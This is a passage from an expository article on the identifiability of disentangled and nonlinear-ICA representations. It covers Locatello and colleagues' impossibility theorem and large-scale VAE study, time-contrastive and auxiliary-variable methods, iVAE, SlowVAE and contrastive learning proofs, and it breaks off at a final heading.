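By the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers were training networks on unlabelled images in the hope of finding disentangled representations, in which changing a single true factor changes a single learned coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the rotation argument to this project. Their Theorem 1 concerns $n > 1$ factors $s$ with any distribution $P$ that has a density of the form $p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i)$. For every such distribution there is an infinite family of bijective functions $m$, from the support of $s$ to itself, that satisfy

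$$\frac{\partial m_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

$$P(s \leq u) = P(m(s) \leq u) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ in the support of } s.$$

The first condition means every new coordinate depends on every old factor, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The second means the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the old factors.

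The proof follows the three steps above, with an orthogonal matrix $A$ in the middle that has no zero entries. One can construct such a matrix as $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector with no entry equal to zero or $\pm\sqrt{1/2}$. With two factors, $v = (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.87 \\ -0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of output $i$ with respect to factor $j$ is $A_{ij}$ times the slopes of one-variable functions, and these slopes are nonzero almost everywhere. Varying $v$ produces the infinite family.

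A short argument shows that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Suppose a method returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors $s$. The factors $\hat{s} = m(s)$, with the mixing function $f \circ m^{-1}$, would have generated the same distribution of observations. But changing one coordinate of $\hat{s}$ changes every coordinate of $s$, so the representation is completely entangled with respect to $\hat{s}$. The method uses only $x$, whose distribution is the same in both cases, so any representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of $s$ and $\hat{s}$.

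More data wouldn't help identify the factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer given unlimited examples.

Locatello and colleagues call their result "perhaps unsurprisingly" true and acknowledge the similar work from 1999. They say what is new is the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. The construction also works for distributions that aren't symmetric under rotation, such as the uniform distribution.

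The theorem is about arbitrary generative models, so it doesn't show that identification fails for every restricted class of models. In the earlier example with $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$, the true mixing function is linear, whereas the function that produces the same data from $u$ and $z$ is not. A learner with an inductive bias towards linear mixing would find $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $u$ and $z$ were the real factors, it would still return $s_1$ and $s_2$, and would be wrong. Two learners that share this bias would therefore agree in both cases but be correct only in the first. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires both a bias in the learner that selects a particular solution and structure in the data that makes this solution the true one. Real images may well have such structure, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

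The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but don't prove one. Complete entanglement can also involve very little mixing. A rotation by a hundredth of a degree satisfies the first condition, although its outputs are practically the same as the true factors. The argument still works because the family also contains large rotations, such as the one by 45°, and the data can't rule those out.

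### An experiment with 12,000 models

Since the theorem leaves room for helpful biases, Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had them. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a distribution over a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. Training maximizes

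$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right),$$

where $z$ is the code, $q(z \mid x)$ the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ a standard Gaussian. The first term measures the quality of the reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes codes that stray from the Gaussian. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$. As Hyvärinen and colleagues remark, assuming a Gaussian here brings back the rotation problem of factor analysis on top of the nonlinear one.

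| Method | How it changes the VAE objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Sets β above 1, so that codes must match the independent Gaussian more closely |
| AnnealedVAE | Lets the code carry more information as training proceeds |
| FactorVAE | Penalizes dependence between code coordinates, estimated with an extra network |
| β-TCVAE | Penalizes the same dependence, estimated directly from samples |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance of the encoder's means towards the identity matrix |
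| DIP-VAE-II | Pushes the covariance of the sampled codes towards the identity matrix |

Most of these changes encourage the coordinates of the code to be independent or at least uncorrelated. By the theorem, this cannot be enough to identify the factors, because a penalty on dependence is zero for both the true factors and every scrambled version $m(s)$. If the methods work, something else must be helping, such as the architecture of the networks or the way training searches for a solution.

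The seven datasets consisted of small images with known factors, such as the shape, size and position of an object. Three were harder versions of dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes. One had random colours, one had a noisy background, and one had backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Training each method with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds per setting produced 12,600 models and took about two and a half years of GPU time. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten code coordinates.

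Locatello and colleagues scored the models with six published metrics of disentanglement. Two of these test whether a classifier can predict from the codes which true factor was held fixed while the others varied. The other four estimate how strongly each coordinate depends on each factor and summarize these estimates in one number.

Stronger regularization generally made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for several methods the means became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalizes correlation between the means, was the clear exception.

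The disentanglement scores depended surprisingly little on the method. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The share explained by objective and strength together varied widely, from 4% to 93%, depending on the metric and dataset.

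The effect of the random seed is the most relevant result for whether learners agree. Two runs of the same method on the same data can get very different scores. The metrics ignore the order of the coordinates, so relabelling can't explain the difference, and the runs must have represented the factors differently. This would be expected if the model isn't identifiable, but it isn't proof, because some runs may have got stuck short of the best possible loss.

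Unreliable runs would be acceptable if practitioners could pick the good ones without labels. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to do this, but found no consistent relation between disentanglement and the reconstruction error, the training objective or similar quantities. They then tested whether settings transfer by picking the method and strength that scored best on one dataset, metric and seed, training with a different seed, and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the transferred setting did at least as well as the random one.

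| | Different dataset | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Different metric | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| Same metric | 59.3% | 80.7% |

Ties count in favour of transfer, so chance alone would give at least 50%. The 80.7% shows that some settings really are better than others. But finding them this way requires labels for that dataset, so the learning is no longer unsupervised.

Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested the common argument that a disentangled representation should let a later learner get by with fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representations, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have a higher ratio, although two metrics showed some benefit on one dataset. The ratio is also a crude measure, since some AnnealedVAE models had a high ratio only because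 they were inaccurate with any number of examples. On several datasets, higher disentanglement scores did go with higher accuracy, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains rather than how well it separates the factors.

Locatello and colleagues list many limits to their study. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors that took discrete, evenly distributed values. They varied only the regularization strength and kept the architecture, optimizer and code size fixed. They also warn against treating the result on usefulness as final, because few of their models were well disentangled. Models trained with some supervision might have done better.

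### What has changed since 2019

A larger version of the study had the same main findings. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained over 14,000 models for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and added an eighth dataset, of real photographs of a robotic arm. They again report 37% and 59% of the variance explained. Transfer across both metric and dataset matched or beat random choice 52.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% when both stayed the same.

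The same article gives more reason to doubt the metrics than the theorem. One of the six, the mutual information gap, penalizes a factor that is spread over several coordinates, but not a coordinate that combines several factors. Another, DCI Disentanglement, does the reverse. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled. The first scores higher on the mutual information gap (0.66 to 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 to 0.77). Whether one model is "more disentangled" than another can therefore depend entirely on the metric.

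They also came to see disentangled representations as more useful. They cite a study of abstract visual reasoning in which these representations did reduce the number of examples needed, and another in which they helped limit the influence of a sensitive attribute on predictions. Both tasks depend on how a representation arranges its information, whereas the original test mostly depended on whether the information was there.

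Choosing a model without labels remained difficult. Duan and colleagues proposed a heuristic, mentioned in the 2020 commentary, that selects models by their stability. This is sensible if the solutions that training finds repeatedly are the disentangled ones. But varimax is just as stable when it gets uniform factors wrong, so stability is at best indirect evidence of correctness.

Researchers have proposed assumptions that would exclude the scrambled solutions, some of which restrict the mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proves that one such restriction distinguishes the true solution from Darmois's solutions and from many rotated ones, under suitable conditions. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) connects the same principle to VAE training, which may explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle. More recent work includes *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and *Unsupervised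 Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), which proposes "functional orthogonality" as a sufficient condition. Such results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they narrow the class of generative models that it covers.

Others have added information to the data, for example by showing the learner pairs of images that share some factors. The earliest successes used time series. Darmois's $z$ is independent of $x_1$ at the same moment, but the construction does not guarantee that it is independent of $x_1$ a moment earlier. Factors that evolve separately are independent at every delay, so each delay adds another condition that a false solution would have to satisfy.

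## How do time and auxiliary variables make nonlinear factors identifiable?

When the factors in a linear mixture are Gaussian, changes in their variances can identify a rotation that would otherwise remain undetermined. Similarly, if the distributions of the factors in a nonlinear mixture change during a recording, a learner can require its outputs to be independent in every part of the recording, which can rule out false solutions.

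Darmois's ranks, for example, depend on the distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$. If the factors' distributions change, this conditional distribution normally changes too, and the old ranks are no longer evenly spread. The learner could compute new ranks for each segment of the recording, but it would then need a different mixing function for each segment. Identifiability from changing data therefore depends on assuming that the mixing function stays the same while the factors' distribution changes, so that a single unmixing function has to work for every segment.

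### Guessing the time segment

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method:

1. Cut the time series into segments and label each observation with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the label from the observation. Its last hidden layer computes features $h(x)$, and a logistic regression on these features predicts the segment.
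3. Discard the logistic regression and run linear ICA on the features.

The predictions themselves are of no interest. The task is useful because the network can do it well only by representing how the distribution of the data differs between segments. With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the best possible classifier satisfies

$$w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x),$$

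where $p_\tau$ is the density of the observations in segment $\tau$, and $w_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ are the regression weights for that segment.

Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the factors are independent within each segment, with densities of the form

$$\log p_\tau(s_i) = \lambda_i(\tau)\, q(s_i) - \log Z_i(\tau).$$

The function $q$ is the same in every segment, $\lambda_i(\tau)$ changes between segments, and $Z_i$ makes the density integrate to 1. For example, $q(s) = -s^2/2$ gives a zero-mean Gaussian with variance $1/\lambda_i(\tau)$. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and the network needs as many features as there are factors.

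The last assumption is a diversity condition. Let $L$ be the matrix with one row per segment, one column per factor and entries $\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)$. Its rank must equal the number of factors, $n$, so the factors can't all change in step.

### Subtracting a reference segment

Suppose two learners both fit the distribution of the data perfectly in every segment. One has factors $s = g(x)$, where $g$ is the inverse of its mixing function, and the other has factors $\hat{s} = \hat{g}(x)$. The first learner's log density is

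$$\log p_\tau(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\, q(s_i) + \log\lvert\det J_g(x)\rvert - \log Z(\tau),$$

where $Z(\tau)$ is the product of the $Z_i(\tau)$. The determinant of the Jacobian $J_g$, the matrix of derivatives of $g$, measures how much $g$ stretches or compresses volume near $x$. It depends on the unknown function in a complicated way, but it is the same in every segment because the mixing function is. Subtracting the log density of segment 1 removes it:

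$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x) = \sum_i \left[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\right] q(s_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side is a property of the data, so the second learner must arrive at the same value from its own factors. Equating the two expressions for all segments gives

$$L\,q(s) = \hat{L}\,q(\hat{s}) + \beta,$$

with $q$ applied to each factor separately and the constants collected in $\beta$. If $L$ has rank $n$, we can solve for $q(s)$:

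$$q(s) = A\,q(\hat{s}) + c.$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ are the same for every observation, so the two learners' values of $q$ can differ only by a linear map.

For time-contrastive learning, the classifier takes the place of the second learner, giving $q(s) = A\,h(x) + d$. The values $q(s_i)$ are independent of one another. They also can't be Gaussian, because $q$ has an upper limit. Linear ICA can therefore remove $A$, up to order and scale.

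The same subtraction appears in many later proofs. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the log density of the latent variables under a condition, subtract their log density under a reference condition, and call the result the condition's "attribute potential". They use it to express results from nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning in one form, and to work out when models that agree on the observed conditions must also agree on unseen ones.

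### Two Gaussian factors with changing variances

Take two zero-mean Gaussian factors and three segments with variances $(1,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$. Since $\lambda$ is one over the variance, the differences from segment 1 are

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -3/4 & 0 \\ 0 & -3/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

leaving out the row of zeros for segment 1 itself. The rank is two, so the proof goes through. If the variances are $(1,1)$, $(4,4)$ and $(9,9)$ instead, then

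$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -3/4 & -3/4 \\ -8/9 & -8/9 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one. The log density ratios make the difference easy to see.

| Variances in the segment | Log density ratio to segment 1, without the constant |
|---|---|
| (4, 1) | $\tfrac{3}{8}s_1^2$ |
| (1, 4) | $\tfrac{3}{8}s_2^2$ |
| (4, 4) | $\tfrac{3}{8}(s_1^2 + s_2^2)$ |
| (9, 9) | $\tfrac{4}{9}(s_1^2 + s_2^2)$ |

In the full-rank case, the density of an observation with $s_1 = 2$ is 2.2 times as high in the second segment as in the first. With $s_1 = 0$, the density in the second segment is half that in the first. This ratio does not depend on $s_2$, so someone who can estimate the ratio from the data can calculate $s_1^2$.

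In the rank-one case, every ratio depends only on the distance from the origin. A swirl around the origin leaves the distribution unchanged in all three segments, so the factors are unidentifiable, not just beyond the reach of this proof. Adding more segments with equal variances wouldn't help.

Even with full rank, the ratios contain only the squares of the factors. A zero-mean Gaussian has the same density at $s$ and $-s$ in every segment, so comparing segments can't reveal the sign.

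The matrix $A$ can't mix the squares. To see why, suppose $s_1^2 = a\hat{s}_1^2 + b\hat{s}_2^2 + c$. The left side is never negative and sometimes reaches zero, so $a$ and $b$ can't be negative and $c$ must be zero. If $a$ and $b$ were both positive, the right side would be zero only at $\hat{s} = 0$. But $s_1^2$ is zero along a line, and an invertible function can't map a line to a point. So either $a$ or $b$ is zero, and each squared factor of one learner is a multiple of one squared factor of the other.

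Hyvärinen and Morioka show that a learner can also use invertibility to recover the signs. The observations with $s_1 = 0$ divide the space of observations into two regions, one where $s_1$ is positive and one where it is negative. A learner that knows $s_1^2$ can find this boundary and call either side positive. Smoothness prevents it from flipping the sign of $s_1$ only where $s_2$ is positive, which would fit all three segments equally well but make the recovered factor jump wherever $s_2$ crosses zero. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that recovering signs this way may be very difficult in practice.

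Simulations tested time-contrastive learning on 20 factors with Laplace distributions, mixed by neural networks of various depths. The method recovered the factors' absolute values reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the methods compared with it failed. More segments improved recovery, and deeper mixing networks made it worse.

Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained their model on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers, cut into 12.5-second segments. A single classifier trained to distinguish all segments of all sessions mostly learned artefacts that differed between sessions, so they gave each session its own classifier on top of the shared features. In other sessions, a separate, simple classifier predicted whether the volunteers were seeing, hearing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. It was more accurate with the learned features than with features from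 the baseline methods. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it can't confirm that the model recovered the true factors, because nobody knows what they are.

### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed permutation-contrastive learning in 2017 for time series in which each factor's distribution stays fixed over time but its value depends on its own past. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes the method and then generalizes it.

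The network sees real pairs of successive observations, $(x(t), x(t-1))$, and shuffled pairs, $(x(t), x(t^*))$, where $t^*$ is a random time. Training teaches it to tell them apart with a score of the form

$$\sum_i \psi_i\big(h_i(x(t)),\, h_i(x(t-1))\big),$$

so each term compares one feature at two times. The best score is the log density of the pair as a real pair minus its log density as a shuffled one. Both densities contain the same two Jacobian terms, one for each observation, and they cancel again. What remains is

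$$\sum_i \log \frac{p(s_i(t),\, s_i(t-1))}{p(s_i(t))\,p(s_i(t-1))},$$

a sum in which each term contains a single factor. The learned features match the factors elementwise if each factor depends on its past strongly enough and in a way that is, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough. The factors may all have the same statistical properties. That was an advance on a 2014 proof by Sprekeler and colleagues, which required every factor to have a different autocorrelation function.

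Gaussian series show why the dependence matters. If two Gaussian factors have the same autocorrelation, the log ratio depends only on the lengths of the vectors $s(t)$ and $s(t-1)$ and on their inner product. A swirl turns points at different distances from the origin by different angles, which changes the inner product, so it can be detected from the pairs. A fixed rotation can't be detected this way because it changes neither the lengths nor the inner product. The time dependence therefore rules out the nonlinear scrambles but leaves the same rotation ambiguity as in factor analysis. If the autocorrelations differ, the data determine the rotation as well.

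### From time to any auxiliary variable

The time index and the past are both examples of an auxiliary variable $u$, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the factors. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner require only that the factors be independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u).$$

Other suggested choices for $u$ include a class label, the position of a patch within an image, the sound that accompanies a picture, or the stimulus in a brain experiment. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) adds to these a second, randomly perturbed view of the same object. The label of an environment created by an intervention can also serve as $u$.

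The network again learns to tell real pairs $(x, u)$ from shuffled pairs $(x, u^*)$, where $u^*$ comes from another observation chosen at random. Its score has the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i(x), u)$. With unlimited data, the features recover the factors elementwise, with no unknown matrix remaining and no assumption of an exponential form. This requires the feature extractor $h$ to be smooth and invertible, and $u$ to change the factors in more ways than before.

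The proof reuses a step from linear ICA. Write each true factor as a function of the learned ones, $s_i = v_i(\hat{s})$. At the optimum,

$$\sum_i \psi_i(\hat{s}_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(\hat{s}), u) - \log p(v(\hat{s})).$$

Differentiate with respect to two different learned factors, $\hat{s}_j$ and $\hat{s}_k$. The left-hand side vanishes because each of its terms contains only one of them. This leaves

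$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat{s}_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat{s}_k} + q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial \hat{s}_j\,\partial \hat{s}_k} \right] = \text{a term without } u,$$

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to $s_i$. Subtracting the equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes the right-hand side. At any given point there are now $2n$ unknowns, namely $n$ products of slopes and $n$ cross-derivatives, and every further value of $u$ supplies one linear equation for them. If $2n$ further values supply linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero. When the products of slopes are zero for every pair $j$ and $k$, each true factor depends on just one learned factor.

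Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this requirement the Assumption of Variability. At every point, there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$ that give $2n$ independent equations, so two factors require at least five values. The three segments in the variance example are too few, and adding more wouldn't satisfy the assumption, because changing the variance multiplies $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ by the same number. Each factor therefore contributes only one independent direction, but the proof requires two. A separate theorem covers such simple families. It requires only $n+1$ values of $u$ but leaves the matrix $A$ undetermined, as time-contrastive learning does.

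In simulations with five factors, the new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. The networks didn't enforce the invertibility that the elementwise theorem assumes, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner hope practical versions can do without it.

### A variational autoencoder with a changing prior

Contrastive training finds factors but doesn't produce a model that can generate data. The identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, which *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* introduced, does both. An ordinary VAE compares every code $z$ with the same Gaussian. The iVAE learns a separate prior $p(z \mid u)$ for each value of $u$, always with independent coordinates, and maximizes

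$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x, u)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid u)\right).$$

A scrambled code now has to keep its coordinates independent under every value of $u$.

The theory allows more measurements than factors and adds noise to the observations. The noise blurs the distributions of two competing models in the same way. Under a mild condition on the noise, one can undo the blur mathematically, so models that agree with noise also agree without it. The rest of the proof is the subtraction of a reference condition. If each factor has an exponential density with $k$ functions $T_{i,1}, \dots, T_{i,k}$ in place of the single $q$, and $nk+1$ values of $u$ give an invertible matrix of differences, then

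$$T(s) = A\,\hat{T}(\hat{s}) + c.$$

With further smoothness conditions, $A$ reduces to a permutation in two cases. The first is $k \geq 2$, as for Gaussians whose means and variances both change. In this case $A$ permutes whole factors but may still mix the functions belonging to one factor. The second is $k = 1$ with a non-monotonic function, such as the square in the variance example.

But $A$ can't be removed if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. Compare a condition with mean vector $\mu$ with one where the means are zero. If all variances are 1, the log density ratio is

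$$\mu^\top s - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2,$$

which is linear in the factors. Rotating the factors and their means together gives another set of independent Gaussians with unit variance, so both versions fit under every condition. In this case the learner gets the factors up to a linear map and no further, however many conditions it observes.

The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations. That claim was later withdrawn because of an error in the proof, although the paper's experiments suggest that the result may hold. The paper also proves that an iVAE converges to the right solution given unlimited data, provided that training finds the best value of the objective and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the factors given the data.

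The main experiment used five-dimensional data in 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, mixed by a neural network with a little noise. With five factors, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. The comparison is uneven, since only the iVAE received the segment labels, but the theorem is about how such labels make the factors identifiable. The simulation was also built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

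A second simulation showed a weakness of time-contrastive learning. The mean of one measured variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The time-contrastive network classified segments accurately without unmixing the data, so it failed to recover the factors. The iVAE has to model all the data, so it couldn't rely on that one variable.

### Sparse changes in natural video

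In all these simulations, the researchers designed the factors to change. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, studied how factors change in natural video. Using object outlines from YouTube clips and driving scenes, they measured over 300,000 frame-to-frame transitions in the position and size of objects. Most changes were tiny and a few were large, a much sparser distribution than a Gaussian.

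Their model gives the factors a standard Gaussian distribution at one moment and makes the density of the next values proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i \lvert s_i(t) - s_i(t-1)\rvert^\alpha\Big).$$

If $\alpha$ is below 2 and the learner uses the true values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign. The proof first shows that any map between two perfect solutions must preserve lengths and distances, which leaves only rotations and reflections. Sparsity then fixes the axes. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and an object moves 2 units horizontally, the sum in the exponent is 2. After a 45° rotation, the same movement changes both coordinates by 1.41. The sum rises to 2.83, so the rotated model assigns the movement the wrong probability. With $\alpha = 2$, the sum is 4 in both cases, so the rotation doesn't change the probability.

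Klindt and colleagues built SlowVAE, a VAE that uses this prior with $\alpha = 1$. They compared it with permutation-contrastive learning and with Ada-GVAE, a method for pairs of images that share some factors. KITTI Masks contains pedestrian outlines from driving videos, with position and size as the true factors. Natural Sprites contains drawn shapes that follow the motion of real objects. The table gives the MCC in percent, averaged over ten random seeds.

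| Method | KITTI Masks, 0.05 s apart | KITTI Masks, 0.15 s apart | Natural Sprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-contrastive learning | 52.6 | 58.5 | 51.7 |
| Ada-GVAE | 62.6 | 67.6 | 48.4 |
| SlowVAE | 66.1 | 79.6 | 49.1 |

SlowVAE did clearly best on the outlines 0.15 seconds apart, and a version with $\alpha = 2$ did much worse, as the theorem predicts. But SlowVAE's score of 79.6 is well short of perfect recovery, and it had no advantage on Natural Sprites. Klindt and colleagues suspect that the Natural Sprites result is partly due to the MCC, which handles shapes and angles badly. The real data also violate the theorem's assumptions. The measured changes fit $\alpha \approx 0.5$ better than 1, and the factors aren't independent, because motion typically changes both an object's position and its apparent size.

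### Hidden states and dependent factors

Time is always available as an auxiliary variable, but the moments when the factors' distribution changes may be unknown. Suppose a segment of a brain recording covers half a quiet period and half an active one that raises the variance of both factors. Large values of the two factors then tend to occur together, so the factors are dependent within the segment and the theorems don't apply.

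A hidden Markov model infers the state instead of requiring it to be observed. The state tends to persist, so neighbouring observations usually come from the same state. Under suitable conditions, the dependence between neighbours determines the distribution of observations in each state, up to the names of the states. The segment proof then applies with states in place of segments. This approach requires an assumption about how the states evolve, typically that all dependence over time passes through them. Other models avoid the need for $u$ by restricting the mixing function.

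The auxiliary variable $u$ has to carry information that the observation $x$ lacks, so it can't be computed from $x$. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give the example $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ with $u = x_1$. Once $u$ is known, $s_1 = u - s_2$, so the factors are completely dependent. If some function of $x$ could serve as $u$, ordinary data without time structure would identify the factors, which would contradict Darmois's result.

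Even an observed $u$ may leave the factors dependent, as with position and size in video. Independently modulated components analysis, which Klindt and colleagues credit to later work by Khemakhem, relaxes the assumption. The idea is to let the density contain an arbitrary term $B(s)$ that is the same under every condition:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = B(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i(u)\,q(s_i) - \log Z(u).$$

The factors can now depend on one another through $B$, but subtracting a reference condition removes both $B$ and the Jacobian term. Linear ICA can no longer remove the matrix $A$, because the values $q(s_i)$ may be dependent. In the variance example, the argument about squeezing a line into a point still works because it doesn't rely on independence. However, $u$ must still act on each factor separately. If $u$ also changes how the factors depend on one another, the subtraction leaves a term that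 mixes them.

Agreement between learners wouldn't reveal such a failure. Two time-contrastive networks that both classify optimally reproduce the same log density ratios between segments, even if no set of factors independent within segments produced the data. As long as their regression weights have full rank, their features are therefore the same up to a linear map.

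## What do paired views and data augmentations identify?

The methods that use time or another auxiliary variable need a label for every observation, but photographs collected from the web rarely come with a suitable one. Practitioners instead make two altered copies of each photograph, called views, and train a network to represent both similarly. The alterations, such as random crops or colour shifts, are called data augmentations. Because the learner is trained on pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$, a false solution has to fit the distribution of the pairs as well as that of the single images. The factors that the pairs determine depend on what changes between the two views, and by how much.

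### Contrastive learning

A network could represent both views identically by mapping every image to the same point. Contrastive learning prevents this collapse with negatives, which are other images chosen at random. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. An encoder $r$ turns each image into a vector of length 1, and training minimizes the InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{r(x)^\top r(\tilde{x})/\tau}}{e^{r(x)^\top r(\tilde{x})/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{r(x)^\top r(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

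The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner $\tilde{x}$ from a set that also contains $M$ negatives $x_i^-$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. If $\tau = 0.5$, the partner has a dot product of 0.9, and three negatives have dot products of 0.1, 0 and −0.4, then the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. A collapsed encoder gives all four candidates the same score, so the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39.

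InfoNCE's task resembles that of permutation-contrastive learning, but the score in permutation-contrastive learning has a separate term for each feature, which ties each feature to one factor. InfoNCE with a dot-product score can't determine the axes, because a dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together.

### Recovering the factors up to a rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that under certain conditions a rotation (possibly with a reflection) is all that remains undetermined. They assume that the factors $s$ are uniform on the unit sphere and that the mixing function is invertible. The partner's factors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a Gaussian on a sphere:

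$$p(\tilde{s} \mid s) \propto e^{\kappa\, s^\top \tilde{s}}.$$

It peaks at $s$ and falls off equally in all directions, faster if $\kappa$ is larger. The function $h(s)$ gives the representation in terms of the true factors. The proof has three steps.

1. With unlimited negatives, the best score for a candidate is its log density as a partner minus its log density as a random image, up to a term that is the same for all candidates. Because the mixing function is invertible, we can write both densities in terms of the factors, and the Jacobian terms cancel. Because the factors are uniform, the density of a random image's factors is constant. The score therefore has to match $\log p(\tilde{s} \mid s)$. If the factors weren't uniform, it would also have to include $-\log p(\tilde{s})$, which a dot product generally can't represent.
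2. The von Mises–Fisher assumption makes the true log density a dot product too. Equating the two gives $h(s)^\top h(\tilde{s})/\tau = \kappa\, s^\top \tilde{s} + a(s)$. Setting $\tilde{s} = s$ makes both dot products 1, so $a(s) = 1/\tau - \kappa$. This is zero if $\tau = 1/\kappa$, and then $h(s)^\top h(\tilde{s}) = s^\top \tilde{s}$ for every pair. (A network that can rescale its output doesn't need the right temperature in advance.)
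3. The rest is geometry. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the unit vectors along the true axes. Since $h$ preserves dot products, the vectors $h(e_i)$ are also perpendicular and of length 1. The coordinate of $h(s)$ along $h(e_i)$ is $h(s)^\top h(e_i) = s^\top e_i = s_i$. So $h(s) = Qs$, where the orthogonal matrix $Q$ has the $h(e_i)$ as its columns.

A different pair distribution can also fix the axes. Zimmermann and colleagues show this for factors that are uniform in a box, with pair densities proportional to $e^{-\delta(s, \tilde{s})}$. If $\delta$ comes from an $L^\alpha$ norm with $\alpha \geq 1$ and $\alpha \neq 2$, and the loss uses the same $\delta$ to measure similarity, the factors are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Sparse changes also fixed the axes for SlowVAE. On the pedestrian outlines used to test SlowVAE, with pairs taken 0.05 seconds apart, a contrastive loss built for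 sparse changes reached an MCC of 77%, compared with 66% for SlowVAE and 58% for a contrastive loss built for Gaussian changes.

In simulations with ten factors, linear recovery was robust to many violations of the assumptions. $R^2$ stayed above 98% when the factors or the pairs had the wrong distribution. It fell sharply only when the factors clustered more tightly than the pairs, so that paired images were no more alike than random ones. Individual factors were recovered less reliably. The MCC fell to between 44% and 60% when the factors' space had no known boundary and either the true or the assumed pair distribution was Gaussian.

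Recovery was worse still with real augmentations. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 images of a teapot from ten known factors, such as its position, rotation and colour, and called the dataset 3DIdent. An encoder whose outputs lay in a box, as the factors did, reached an $R^2$ of 97% with pairs drawn as the theory requires. The usual spherical encoder reached 66% with the same pairs and 46% with pairs produced by standard image augmentations.

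### Factors that change by different amounts

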